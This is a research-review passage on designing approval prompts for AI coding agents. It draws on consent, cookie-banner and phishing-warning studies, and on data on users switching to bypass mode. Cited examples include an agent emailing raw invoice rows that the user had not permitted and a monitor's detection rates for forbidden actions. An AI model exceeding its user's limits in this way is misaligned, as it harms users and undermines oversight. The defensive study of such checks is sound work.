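Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, compared several kinds of forced reading, some with an added gate. They asked 293 American parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app and to decide whether to allow it. The parents did not know the study was about the privacy policy.

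The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of six designs. All the parents received the same policy of more than 1,000 words and had to scroll to the end of each page to continue.

| Design | What it adds to the policy | Consent requires passing the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing | No |
| Highlights | Marks the statements that the quiz covers | No |
| Paced sections | Adds highlights and splits the policy into six pages, each shown for at least five seconds | No |
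| Highlights with explanations | Adds highlights with short notes in simpler language beside them | Yes |
| Paced sections with explanations | Combines the highlights, notes, six pages and five-second minimum | Yes |
| Timed recap | Follows the plain policy with seven illustrated slides on its key terms, each shown for at least five seconds | Yes |

The parents then took a six-question quiz without being able to look back at the policy. Topics included how a parent could get a child's data deleted and how the company settles disputes, and passing took five correct answers. In the three designs with a gate, parents who failed saw which answers were wrong but not the right ones. They then reviewed the material and took the same quiz again, and those who failed twice could not consent. In the other three designs, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever their score.

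| Design | Passed on first attempt | Median reading time | Found the time a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 8 of 46 (17.4%) | 10 s | 17.4% |
| Highlights | 9 of 47 (19.1%) | 8 s | 19.1% |
| Paced sections | 15 of 49 (30.6%) | 55 s | 24.5% |
| Highlights with explanations | 10 of 48 (20.8%) | 39 s | 40.8% |
| Paced sections with explanations | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 51 s | 43.6% |
| Timed recap | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 70 s, including the slides | 31.2% |

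Forced scrolling did not make people read. Ten seconds is long enough to scroll to the bottom of a page but not to read 1,000 words, and reading them in 55 seconds would take several times the ordinary reading speed. Still, only 13 of the 293 parents disagreed that they had fully read the policy, and 81.5% of the plain-text group felt they understood it.

The timed recap and the paced sections had the highest pass rates, but neither reliably beat plain text. Six designs make 15 possible pairs, so some differences will look convincing by chance, and the researchers corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. After the correction, the only reliable difference in pass rates was the timed recap's lead over the paced sections with explanations. Average scores ranged from 52% to 63% and did not differ reliably. With about 50 parents per design, however, the study could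 easily have missed a real benefit. If the recap did help, the timer may not be the reason, since those parents also saw the key terms twice, the second time in simpler words.

The two paced designs had the same pages and the same five-second minimum, but the version with explanations had about half the pass rate of the other. The difference could be chance, or the explanations could have drawn attention away from the policy, since parents who had more to read did not spend longer reading.

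The burden seems to have come more from the tests than from the timers. Adding pages with a minimum time to the highlighted policy raised the share of parents who complained by about five percentage points. All three designs with a quiz gate drew more complaints than any design without one, and most parents in those three groups had to go through the material and the quiz twice. The true burden may be higher, because 914 of the 1,207 people who began the study did not finish. Although most of them left near the beginning, the results may exclude the least patient people.

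### Why people scroll past the text

Part of the explanation may be a reflex people learned from other screens. In *Trained to accept*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software license agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite requests and button labels that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to accept, although social psychology research had suggested that politeness would increase acceptance.

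Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help pages to tell careful answers from automatic ones. They concluded that people had become used to dialogs that leave no real choice, presumably because license agreements are so common. Vance and colleagues later found a similar carry-over between score boxes and Firefox's permission requests. An agent prompt with a long scrolling text box and an "I agree" button would resemble the license agreements that people have the most practice ignoring.

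People read terms when they have a reason to. *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2019) reports a trial for the British government in which 1,812 people pretended to buy a T-shirt. They knew that questions would follow and that each correct answer would earn them about 10 pence. When the terms were behind a link, people answered about 3.4 of 8 questions correctly. Showing the full terms in a scrollable box raised this to about 4.3, and summarizing four key terms as questions and answers raised it to about 4.6. None of these versions required people to scroll or wait. The payment makes these readers unusually motivated, but a programmer whose own files are at risk also has a reason to read.

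Extra reading time may not itself improve understanding. Penn State's *Layout change can make licensing agreements more agreeable* describes an experiment in which 52 people installed a program after seeing a standard license, one they had to scroll through, or a paraphrase spread over several pages. People who saw the paraphrase spent longer on it and understood more. The analysis attributed the better understanding to a more favorable attitude toward the text, not to the extra time, though 52 people are too few to separate those causes with confidence. If the analysis is right, a friendly summary of an agent's dangerous command could help people understand the command but also make them like it more.

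In *Don't accept all and continue* (2023), Gerber, Stöver and colleagues found that a timer by itself had no significant effect on which buttons people clicked in website tracking notices. Color highlighting and a social cue also had no significant effect. With 167 participants divided among several designs, the study could have missed a modest effect.

### Consent from people who failed the quiz

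If forced exposure does not get people to read, a test can show that they haven't. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 110 parents in the three designs without a gate failed the quiz, and 97.3% of them consented anyway. Of the 32 who passed, 96.9% consented. Consent was therefore almost useless as a sign that a parent had understood.

In the same figures, parents who understood the policy agreed to it just as often as those who did not, so it is unclear what better understanding would achieve. The parents who understood it may have had no reason to refuse, because the decision was hypothetical and the policy was much like those of other children's apps. The experiment also included no dangerous policy that parents should have rejected, so it could not show whether comprehension lowers the unsafe approval rate, which is the purpose of testing it in a permission prompt.

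Of the 151 parents in the gated designs, 84 failed the quiz on both attempts and so could not consent. Among the 113 who retook it, 66.4% improved their score, but only 29 passed. The pass rate on the retake was 34% for parents who had the paced sections with explanations, 21.4% for those who had the timed recap, and 18.4% for those who had the highlights with explanations.

The second reading may explain little of the improvement. All but one of the questions had four options, and the parents knew which of their answers were wrong. Someone who kept the right answers and guessed among the remaining options on the other questions would gain about one question on average, roughly what the retakers gained. The retakers corrected about half of their mistakes, more than guessing would achieve, but they also changed about a fifth or more of their right answers to wrong ones. On the hardest question,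 which was about settling disputes, 31.5% of the retakers who first got it wrong corrected it, close to the one in three expected from guessing among the remaining options.

Some medical studies that enroll people through phone apps already require them to pass a comprehension test. *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program* describes a test with four questions. *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent* (Doerr, Truong and colleagues, 2017) describes a Parkinson's disease study that required a perfect score on five questions. Anyone who missed one went back to the start of the consent screens, but could try as often as they liked. In six months, 9,846 people enrolled.

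Comments that participants later left in the app show that some had passed the test without understanding the study. One participant asked whether the app's activities helped with the disease, although a consent screen had said that the study was not a treatment. Another asked whether taking time off was "permissible", although two of the five test questions were about the right to skip activities or withdraw. The comments don't show how common such misunderstandings were, but a person with unlimited attempts can pass by trying different answers until one works.

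Comprehension tests can also keep many people out. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* reports that almost 60% of users dropped out at the entrance exam for Harvard's Personal Genome Project, even though the project supplied a study guide. That dropout rate may be acceptable for research in which people hand over their genetic data once. But a programmer who faces a similar exam many times a day can avoid it by switching to bypass mode.

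### A required click on "Why?"

A tool can require people to open an explanation without requiring them to answer a question correctly. Ma, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical Friction in Password Creation*, tested this on 128 people who thought they were creating a password to log in to a survey. Everyone saw a password strength meter. One group saw only the meter, another also saw brief tips about weaknesses in their password, and a third also saw longer tips that gave reasons. The third group had to click "Why?" beside at least one tip before continuing.

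After a survey of about five minutes, all participants created a new password with only the meter as a guide, then took a quiz on the rules. On questions about using symbols, people who had been made to click answered 91.7% correctly, compared with 47.8% for those who had seen only the meter, a difference that remained significant after statistical correction. People who had seen the brief and longer tips scored 61.4% and 63.8%, which did not differ reliably from the meter alone.

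The advantage did not extend much beyond symbols. On questions about using numbers, the people who had to click scored 62.5%, below both of the other groups that saw tips. Across all the questions that matched the tips people had seen, the three groups scored between 63% and 64%. When making their second password, people in the brief-tip and required-click groups fixed similar shares of the flagged weaknesses, more than 90% in both. Each group that saw tips had only 22 to 30 people, and different people saw different tips, so the result for symbols is best treated as a promising exception.

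The quiz also followed within minutes, so the study does not show whether anyone remembered the rules a week later. It recommends using required acknowledgment sparingly, for instance after someone has broken a rule repeatedly, and relaxing it once they comply.

A password rule is easier to teach than the judgment needed to approve an agent's action, because the same rule applies to every password. Understanding why one command was dangerous may not help users much in judging the next. But some facts are useful again, and a programmer who learns that "origin" usually means the shared server can recognize it in later commands. Requiring users to click on an explanation could therefore be worthwhile the first few times such a word appears, and pointless after that.

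### What one question would cost

People read privacy policies and permission prompts under very different conditions. The parents read one long document once and answered from memory, whereas a programmer sees short requests all day, and each request stays on screen while they decide. Forced scrolling is irrelevant to a one-line command. When an agent submits a long script, it prevents people from approving lines that never appeared on their screen, but it cannot make them read those lines.

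The most plausible comprehension test for an agent is a single question about what the action would do. The parents took a median of 65.5 to 115 seconds to complete the six-question quiz, depending on the design, or about 11 to 19 seconds per question. The table applies those times to an agent's prompts.

| When the tool asks a question | Questions per day | Time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action, at 50 prompts a day | 50 | 9 to 16 minutes |
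| Before one prompt in ten | 5 | 1 to 1.5 minutes |
| Before two high-stakes actions | 2 | 20 to 40 seconds |

People might answer faster with the request in front of them, but wrong answers would add time. Asking a comprehension question before every action would take about as long as making people retype text each time, and several times as long as a five-second wait.

A comprehension question can catch an automatic answer, which a timer cannot. Suppose that whenever an agent wants to delete branches, the programmer must first say whether they are on the programmer's own machine or the shared server. After forty routine deletions from their own machine, the programmer chooses "my machine" out of habit. The forty-first command would delete branches from the server, so the answer is wrong and the tool blocks the deletion. Habituation helps the programmer here because it makes them most likely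 to answer wrongly when the request is unusual.

A comprehension question works only if the usual answer differs from the dangerous one. If the question appears only before deletions on the shared server, the right answer is always "the shared server", and people will soon choose it automatically. A tool would need to ask the question before some routine requests as well, perhaps one in ten, to keep the answer unpredictable. None of these experiments tested this.

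How the tool handles a wrong answer matters as much as the question. With two options, a guess is right half the time, and a second try after a wrong guess is always right. After a wrong answer, the tool could state the effect of the requested action in plain words and require a new decision, instead of letting the person try the question again. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that consent screens save the extra review for people who show that they need it. A programmer who had read the request properly would then face only one question.

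The program around the model has to work out the right answer to a comprehension question itself, as it does with a description for the person to retype, and for an unfamiliar script it often can't. When the program can determine the script's effect, displaying it takes less effort than asking about it and may achieve much of the benefit. The question is worth adding only where people are likely to overlook what the prompt displays.

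A user can answer a comprehension question correctly and still approve an unwise action. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the user could correctly answer a question about the email to the auditor without knowing what the attached file contained. If the program had tracked where the file's contents came from, it could have warned the user or blocked the email without a quiz.

Given these limits, a comprehension question might be justified only for actions that people cannot undo, that come up rarely, and whose effect the program can work out for itself. Examples include deleting data shared among colleagues and making a large payment to a new recipient. Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, cite an argument by Böhme and Grossklags that systems should leave only the most important decisions to users, so that people do not get used to ignoring notices.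 Questions in agent prompts should be limited for the same reason.

Saving an allow-rule is the decision most like agreeing to a policy, because the person reads it once and it then governs many actions they will never see. Suppose a programmer wants to allow every command that starts with `git push`, which normally uploads work to a server. The rule would also cover `git push origin --delete`, which removes a branch from that server. Before saving the rule, the tool could list three commands and ask which of them would now run without a prompt. It can determine the answer exactly by comparing each command with the rule. Nineteen seconds is a short delay for a choice that may approve hundreds of later commands, and a programmer who answers incorrectly can narrow the rule before it takes effect.

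## What the prompt shows and how its choices are laid out

Telling people what an action would do takes less of their time than quizzing them about it. Hossain and colleagues measured how much information a prompt needs. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 agent actions using one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, which are the values an agent passes to a tool, such as an email's recipient and attachment. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of what the agent had done so far. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and added a consequence statement, a sentence or two on what the pending action would do given those steps.

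| What the prompt showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

When the prompt showed exact arguments, people took seven seconds longer per decision and approved 14 fewer unsafe requests out of 120, but only 2 fewer legitimate ones. The third interface prevented another 13 unsafe approvals but took 15 seconds more per decision. It added both the instruction and the log, so it is unclear which of them helped.

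It is uncertain whether the consequence statement prevents more unsafe approvals than the log. After adjusting for task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The evidence that the statement saves time is a little stronger. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log, and the interval for that difference only just excludes zero.

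At these speeds, someone who answers 50 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes on prompts with consequence statements, compared with 14 minutes on short descriptions. Participants also rated their workload higher with the two detailed interfaces, at 43 and 44 out of 100, compared with 27 for the short description. If a tool showed this much detail before every test run, people would have a good reason to stop reading it.

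### The invoice example, step by step

In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent asks to send the auditor a file of raw invoice rows, although the user allowed only summary totals. Neither the short description nor the exact arguments show this.

One log entry does record the missing fact, that the agent selected raw rows. But the person has to notice that entry, connect it to the file and the file to the email, and remember the limit they set at the start.

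Hossain and colleagues designed the fourth interface to do this work for the person, following four principles. It restates the user's intent by quoting the original instruction word for word at the top. It ties the review to the exact action by taking the tool, file and recipient from the program's own records, not from the agent's description of them. It puts the consequence together in one statement directly above the buttons: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the email would send it to the auditor. It lets the person check every claim by opening the log entries behind the statement, and it shows missing evidence as missing.

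The person has to compare the statement with the quoted instruction and decide for themselves whether sending the file would break the rules. The same approach would suit the branch deletion in Anthropic's log. The prompt would quote "clean up old branches" and state that the command deletes branches from the shared server. The person would then see the vague request beside the specific action, although the quotation would not settle which branches the user meant.

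A program can write such statements only if it tracks where data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call the agent actually makes. When the agent writes a file, the monitor treats the file as possibly containing something from every source that went into it. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised 5 false alarms on 120 permitted ones. It was weaker on violations that only earlier steps could reveal, catching 69 of 80, or 51 of those 80 when parts of the agent's activity went unrecorded.

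The volunteers, by contrast, saw only correct statements. If a monitor missed the raw rows, a person could read a confident but incomplete account of the email and approve it with less suspicion than before. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries. They also found that the statement did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

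When the monitor is confident, the tool may not need to ask anyone. In runs with one agent, letting the monitor block actions by itself cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing.

### Tying approval to the action that runs

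An accurate prompt is useless if the program then runs something else. If a person approves an email to the auditor and the agent then changes the recipient, a program that saved only "email approved" would send the changed message. Hossain and colleagues' second principle is that the program ties the approval to the arguments the person reviewed, such as the recipient, and checks again if those arguments change.

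Files need extra care because their contents can change while their names stay the same. If the agent adds rows to report.csv after the person has read it, the name in the approval still matches. The program could detect the change by saving a digital fingerprint of the file when it shows the prompt and checking the file against it just before sending.

A command can have effects the person did not approve, even when it runs exactly as approved. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found this in 9 of 20 runs of a scenario built to test for it. A prompt should therefore distinguish what the program can determine from what it cannot. For a command that runs an unfamiliar script, "runs setup.py; effects unknown" is less reassuring than "installs the package", but more accurate.

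### Order, color and extra clicks

Prompts with the same information can get different answers if they arrange the choices differently. Much of the evidence comes from cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them. Whether to accept is largely a matter of preference, so these experiments show how much layout changes people's answers but not whether it improves their judgment.

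For *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin recruited 563 people in the United States to use a browser extension that showed them cookie banners. The extension chose one of six designs at random for each new site and, where it could, passed the person's choice on to the site. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table gives the results for the usual browsing. The first row shows how people answered a neutral banner, and the other rows show how responses to each design differed from that, in percentage points.

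| Banner | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed it without choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" behind an extra click | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" behind an extra click | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" listed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" listed first, other choices gray | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" listed first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Changing the order or color of the choices shifted answers by about four points at most, so moving "no" to the top of an agent's prompt would probably have little effect. Extra clicks had much larger effects. On the assigned sites, hiding "reject" behind an extra click lowered rejections by 17.8 points, nearly twice as much as in ordinary browsing.

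When "accept" was hidden, most people who would otherwise have accepted closed the banner instead of refusing. If an agent's prompt put approval behind a second screen, many people might dismiss it too, and the program would need a rule for handling that. Guessing what they meant is risky, because 52.2% of Farronato and colleagues' participants believed that closing a banner rejected cookies, while most American sites treat it as acceptance. An agent should treat a dismissed prompt as a refusal, and the prompt should say so.

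An extra click also takes time. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the neutral banner, and going through the settings menu added more than half that time again. For an agent's routine actions, that would be a long delay for a step that reveals nothing new about the request.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found a larger effect in a smaller field experiment. Removing "reject all" from the banner's first page raised acceptance among the 40 participants by 22 to 23 percentage points. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy rules, puts the effect of this change at 20 to 30 points and reports that many changes to a banner's wording had no significant effect. Farronato and colleagues may have found a smaller rise because their banner had a visible close button.

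Nouwens and colleagues also tested offering finer choices on the first page. Listing the purposes of the tracking lowered acceptance by about 9 points, and listing the companies involved lowered it by 20. Yet people consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers. The long lists may have put people off, especially as some company names were gibberish. An agent's prompt that offered narrower permissions beside a plain "yes" might likewise reduce approvals, with few people choosing the narrower option.

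Where the prompt appears can matter too. Nouwens and colleagues compared a box that blocked the page with a banner that left it usable. Among people who answered, the acceptance rate was the same for both, but people ignored the banner 106 times and the box 28 times. If an agent's prompt appears in a side panel, more work may wait for an answer without the answers improving.

### What happens when people accept the default

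A default is the choice that takes effect if the person changes nothing. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) tested defaults on a German shopping site, in one of three experiments with 82,890 visitors in total. Some visitors saw tracking options with the boxes already ticked, so pressing "submit" without changing anything accepted them all. Others saw the boxes unticked, so doing the same accepted none. According to Nouwens and colleagues' summary, acceptance was 83.55% with ticked boxes and 0.16% with unticked ones.

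The closest equivalent in an agent's prompt is the option to save an allow-rule. If a "don't ask again" box were ticked by default, a person who meant to approve one command could approve hundreds. The box should start unticked, and the narrowest form of approval should be the easiest to choose.

Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, tested whether defaults, color and extra steps could steer people toward or away from agreeing. They asked people in Britain for their first impressions of eight news sites that each opened with a consent request. In the first experiment, with 228 people, the designs favored "agree" by selecting it in advance, coloring it blue or putting "do not agree" behind another step. None of these changes had a clear effect, and people agreed 93.8% of the time across the designs.

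In the second experiment, with 255 different people, the same techniques favored "do not agree". Agreement was 53.2% overall. Preselecting refusal multiplied the odds of agreeing by 0.47, and putting agreement behind an extra step multiplied them by 0.38. For someone equally likely to agree or refuse, these techniques would reduce the chance of agreeing from 50% to about 32% and 28%, respectively. Color again made no notable difference.

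The large drop in agreement did not come from closer reading. In both experiments, people said they had not read the request at all about 40% of the time, and they said they had read it completely only 10% to 12% of the time. But they misremembered 15.3% of their choices in the second experiment, compared with 2.6% in the first. Many people seem to have clicked as usual and refused without noticing. This fits the idea that the layout changed the answers without informing anyone, although a comparison between separate experiments is less secure than a randomized one.

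If an agent's prompt preselected refusal, people would probably refuse more often for the same reason. This default protects against a stray Enter but does not help anyone understand the request better. It also stops working once people learn to press the arrow key before Enter.

European rules on tracking push designers toward neutral layouts. Nouwens and colleagues cite an adviser to the EU's highest court who said that the two choices should appear "on an equal footing". Equal size and color also make sense for agent prompts, because the right answer varies from one request to the next. To guard against accidental approvals, a prompt can start with nothing or refusal selected and still give both choices the same size and color.

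### Placing a warning beside the danger

The position of the information people need to decide also matters. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, tested this with 701 people who checked whether the links in ten emails worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link, which leads to a fake site built to steal personal information such as passwords. Some people saw a warning across the top of the email, and others saw one beside the link that showed its real address. In two versions, the original link stopped working, so people had to click the real address inside the warning to continue.

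| Warning | Phishing links clicked |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Across the top of the email | 44% |
| Beside the link, always visible | 34% |
| Beside the link, shown when the pointer reached it | 30% |
| Always visible, with the original link switched off | 16% |
| Shown when the pointer reached the link, with the original link switched off | 9% |

People who saw the warning at the top moved their pointer over more links and stayed longer on the phishing links than people who saw it beside the link, but they still clicked the phishing links more often. They seem to have known that something was wrong but not what it was. A general notice in an agent's prompt, such as "this command may be risky", could have the same weakness. Marking the word "origin" and writing "shared server" beside it would show the person where the danger is.

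The best designs did not reduce clicks on ordinary links, but this may not reflect better judgment, because only dangerous links had warnings and people could do well simply by obeying them. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues therefore added a false alarm. They gave 1,320 people 15 emails, of which three contained phishing links and one contained a safe link with the same warning.

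Making people click the real address again reduced clicks on phishing links from 49.2% to 38.5%. It also reduced clicks on the safe link that carried a false alarm, to 32.8%. People were therefore no more willing to open a safe address than a fraudulent one, although the design had made them look at both. The false alarm always came after the three real warnings, which may have made people more cautious. Still, much of the protection seems to have come from obeying the warning rather than reading the address. If an agent's prompt sometimes labels safe actions as dangerous, people could block useful work in the same way.

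The decisive field should also be visible without a click. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, people never went past the first page in 93.1% of interactions. When a scrolling list of purposes or companies was available, they didn't scroll it in 384 of 560 cases. A "show details" link is therefore a poor place for an email's recipient or the end of a long command. Hossain and colleagues' fourth principle also relies on links, but those lead to the evidence for a statement already on the screen, so someone who never opens them still sees that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

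### Moving or shuffling the buttons

If people approve by habit, a tool could try to break the habit by randomly swapping the "approve" and "deny" buttons. This may seem a natural next step from Vance and colleagues' experiments, in which warnings that kept changing their appearance held attention better.

Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits*, measured how much such changes hurt performance. In a laboratory, 19 people looked at pictures and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the correct name for each. For the first 80 trials, each name appeared on a random side. For the next 80, each name stayed on one side, so people could learn to press the key without looking for the name. For the last 80, the sides were random again.

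A second experiment used dialogs on people's own phones. Each dialog asked for one of two pictures and appeared about five times a day. Each of the three phases lasted at least 22 days, and the analysis covered 12 people.

| | Random at first | Fixed | Random again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, laboratory | 1.16 s | 0.72 s | 1.18 s |
| Correct answers, laboratory | 93.8% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| Response time, phones | 2.49 s | 2.11 s | 2.41 s |
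| Correct answers, phones | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

In the laboratory, moving the names erased all the gains in speed and accuracy that habit had brought. On the phones, it erased most of the gain in speed, but accuracy did not change detectably in any phase. Garaialde and colleagues suggest that interruptions may have caused extra errors on the phones and hidden a gain in accuracy from habit.

For an agent's prompts, the lost time would be trivial, since half a second on each of 50 prompts a day adds up to less than half a minute. Errors matter more. In the laboratory, wrong answers rose from 2.4% to 7.6% when the positions became random again. At those rates, someone answering 50 prompts a day would go from about one wrong answer to about four. Some of those would be approvals of actions the person had meant to refuse, the kind of accident that activation delays are supposed to prevent.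 The phone results suggest that the real increase could be much smaller.

Shuffling also directs attention to the wrong part of the prompt. A person has to read the button labels to find "approve" in a new place, but doesn't have to read the command. After a few days, they could learn to find the word quickly and still ignore everything above it. Garaialde and colleagues did not ask people to judge requests, so their experiments cannot show whether shuffling reduces unsafe approvals. Shuffled buttons would also be difficult for people who use a keyboard or screen reader, since both depend on a stable order.

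Garaialde and colleagues recommend stable layouts for common tasks and deliberate disruption only where a habitual answer could be irreversible or dangerous. In those cases, a separate dialog that requires a different kind of response would break the habit more safely than moving the buttons inside the usual one. The researchers also suggest using response times to detect mindless answers. If someone has answered each of the last ten prompts in under a second, a tool could keep the buttons where they are but show the next consequence statement in larger type.

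### Checking whether a layout informs or steers

A layout can inform people, by helping them treat safe and unsafe requests differently, or steer them, by pushing every answer in the same direction. Measuring approval rates for both safe and unsafe requests helps to distinguish these effects, but the gap between the rates can mislead because steering alone can widen it.

A more reliable measure is the odds of approving a legitimate request divided by the odds of approving an unsafe one. With the short description, Hossain and colleagues' participants approved 110 legitimate requests and refused 10, or odds of 11 to 1. They approved 66 unsafe requests and refused 54, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. The ratio is therefore 9. It would be 1 if people approved both kinds equally often. If a change makes people more or less cautious by multiplying the odds of every approval by the same number, the ratio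 stays the same.

The second row of the table shows what would happen if a designer kept the short description but selected refusal in advance. It assumes that this would multiply the odds of approving every request by 0.47, as it did for consent in Graßl and colleagues' second experiment. The other rows use Hossain and colleagues' counts.

| Prompt | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Gap | Odds ratio |
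|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 37 points | 9 |
| Short description, refusal selected in advance (invented) | 36% | 84% | 47 points | 9 |
| Exact arguments | 43% | 90% | 47 points | 12 |
| Instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 55 points | 15 |
| Same facts with a consequence statement | 24% | 86% | 62 points | 19 |

The invented prompt has the same gap as the one with exact arguments but a lower unsafe approval rate, so a designer who looked only at those two columns might prefer it, although it gives people no new information. The odds ratio shows the difference between the two prompts. It also supports the view that Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts improved people's judgment as well as making them warier, although the groups were too small to say much about any single step. The odds ratio is a rough guide, because a default may sway people who are unsure more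 than people who are certain.

When people agree out of habit, their answers may not reveal whether a design steers them. In Graßl and colleagues' first experiment, almost everyone agreed regardless of the design, so a designer could have concluded that the layouts were harmless. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) proposes measuring how strongly each button stands out on the screen instead. For an agent's prompt, that check could reveal a bright "approve" button beside a faint "deny" button before anyone had used the prompt, but it could not show whether the prompt helped people decide.

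Testers can also ask people, shortly after they answer a prompt, what they chose and what the action would have done. The 15.3% error rate in Graßl and colleagues' second experiment suggests that someone steered by a default may not remember refusing. Someone who understood the invoice prompt should be able to say that the attachment contained raw rows.

The boundary is harder to draw when the program has evidence about the particular request. If a tool highlights "deny" only when a monitor finds a likely violation, the highlight gives the person information but may also replace their judgment with the monitor's. Hossain and colleagues avoided this by stating the consequence without a verdict. A tool that recommends an answer needs to be tested with some wrong recommendations, as in the phishing study with the false alarm. If people follow the wrong ones as readily as the right ones, their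 approvals add little to what the monitor could decide alone.

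## When people turn prompts off

Experiments on prompt design usually measure how people answer the prompts they see, not whether people later tire of the extra effort and switch to bypass mode or save a broad allow-rule. A slower prompt may improve one decision, but after either change, many later requests will go through without the person seeing them.

In a simple model of both effects, total protection is the share of dangerous actions that still reach a person, multiplied by the catch rate, the share of those actions that the person refuses. In an invented example, 100 people each use an agent that attempts one dangerous action. A redesigned prompt raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%, but it takes longer to answer, and 30 more people switch it off.

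| | Plain prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People who keep the prompts on | 80 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 32 | 30 |

In an experiment that made all 100 people answer the prompts, the redesign would stop 60 dangerous actions, compared with 40 for the plain prompt. In ordinary use, where people can turn prompts off, the redesign stops two fewer than the plain prompt. To stop more, it would need at least 54 people to leave it on, about two-thirds as many as leave the plain prompt on.

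In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, every dangerous command reached a person, so the experiment measured only the catch rate, which was 13.6%. If some of those testers use bypass mode at work, the group stops a smaller share of dangerous commands there, because some never reach a person.

In the model, people who turn prompts off are as careful as those who keep them on. If half of the 100 people refuse 60% of dangerous actions and the other half refuse 5%, together they stop about 33 of 100 dangerous actions. If the careless half then turns prompts off, the total falls to 30, but the catch rate on the remaining prompts rises from 33% to 60%. A company that looked only at answered prompts would see a large improvement. If the careful half turned prompts off instead, the total would fall to two or three.

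The model also counts everyone who turns prompts off as unprotected. This is correct for bypass mode, but automated review or a well-configured sandbox would still stop some dangerous actions.

### A small chance of leaving, repeated

A single decision to turn prompts off can last for months, so a small difference in annoyance can add up. Suppose each plain prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making someone turn prompts off for good, and each slower prompt has a 2 in 1,000 chance. The last column shows how many times higher the slower prompt's catch rate would have to be at that point to give the same protection as the plain prompt.

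| Prompts seen | Still using plain prompts | Still using slower prompts | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 98% | 1.01 times |
| 500 | 61% | 37% | 1.65 times |
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% | 2.7 times |

Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would reach 1,000 in four working weeks. The difference would be invisible in an experiment with 12 requests per person, like the one by Hossain and colleagues. The real decline would probably slow, because the most impatient people turn prompts off first.

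### Claude Code users in mid-2026

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

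The 25% figure fits the model best. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, at most 75% of them could have reached a person. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, people would have caught at most about 10% of all dangerous actions. Allow-rules would lower that share further. But some people may use bypass mode only in disposable environments, where a mistake does little harm. The 62% figure is harder to interpret because it combines people who once saved a narrow rule for running tests with people who always work in bypass mode.

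These figures do not measure the effect of any particular kind of friction, because Anthropic did not compare users who had different prompts. People may write allow-rules because the prompts annoy them, but also because they trust the agent or want it to work overnight. In an announcement promoting its automated review product, Anthropic reports that one customer, the payroll company Gusto, said it adopted the product because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely.

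Experienced users also turn prompts off more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. People who turn prompts off may therefore still be watching the agent, but they can interrupt too late to stop an irreversible action, such as sending an email.

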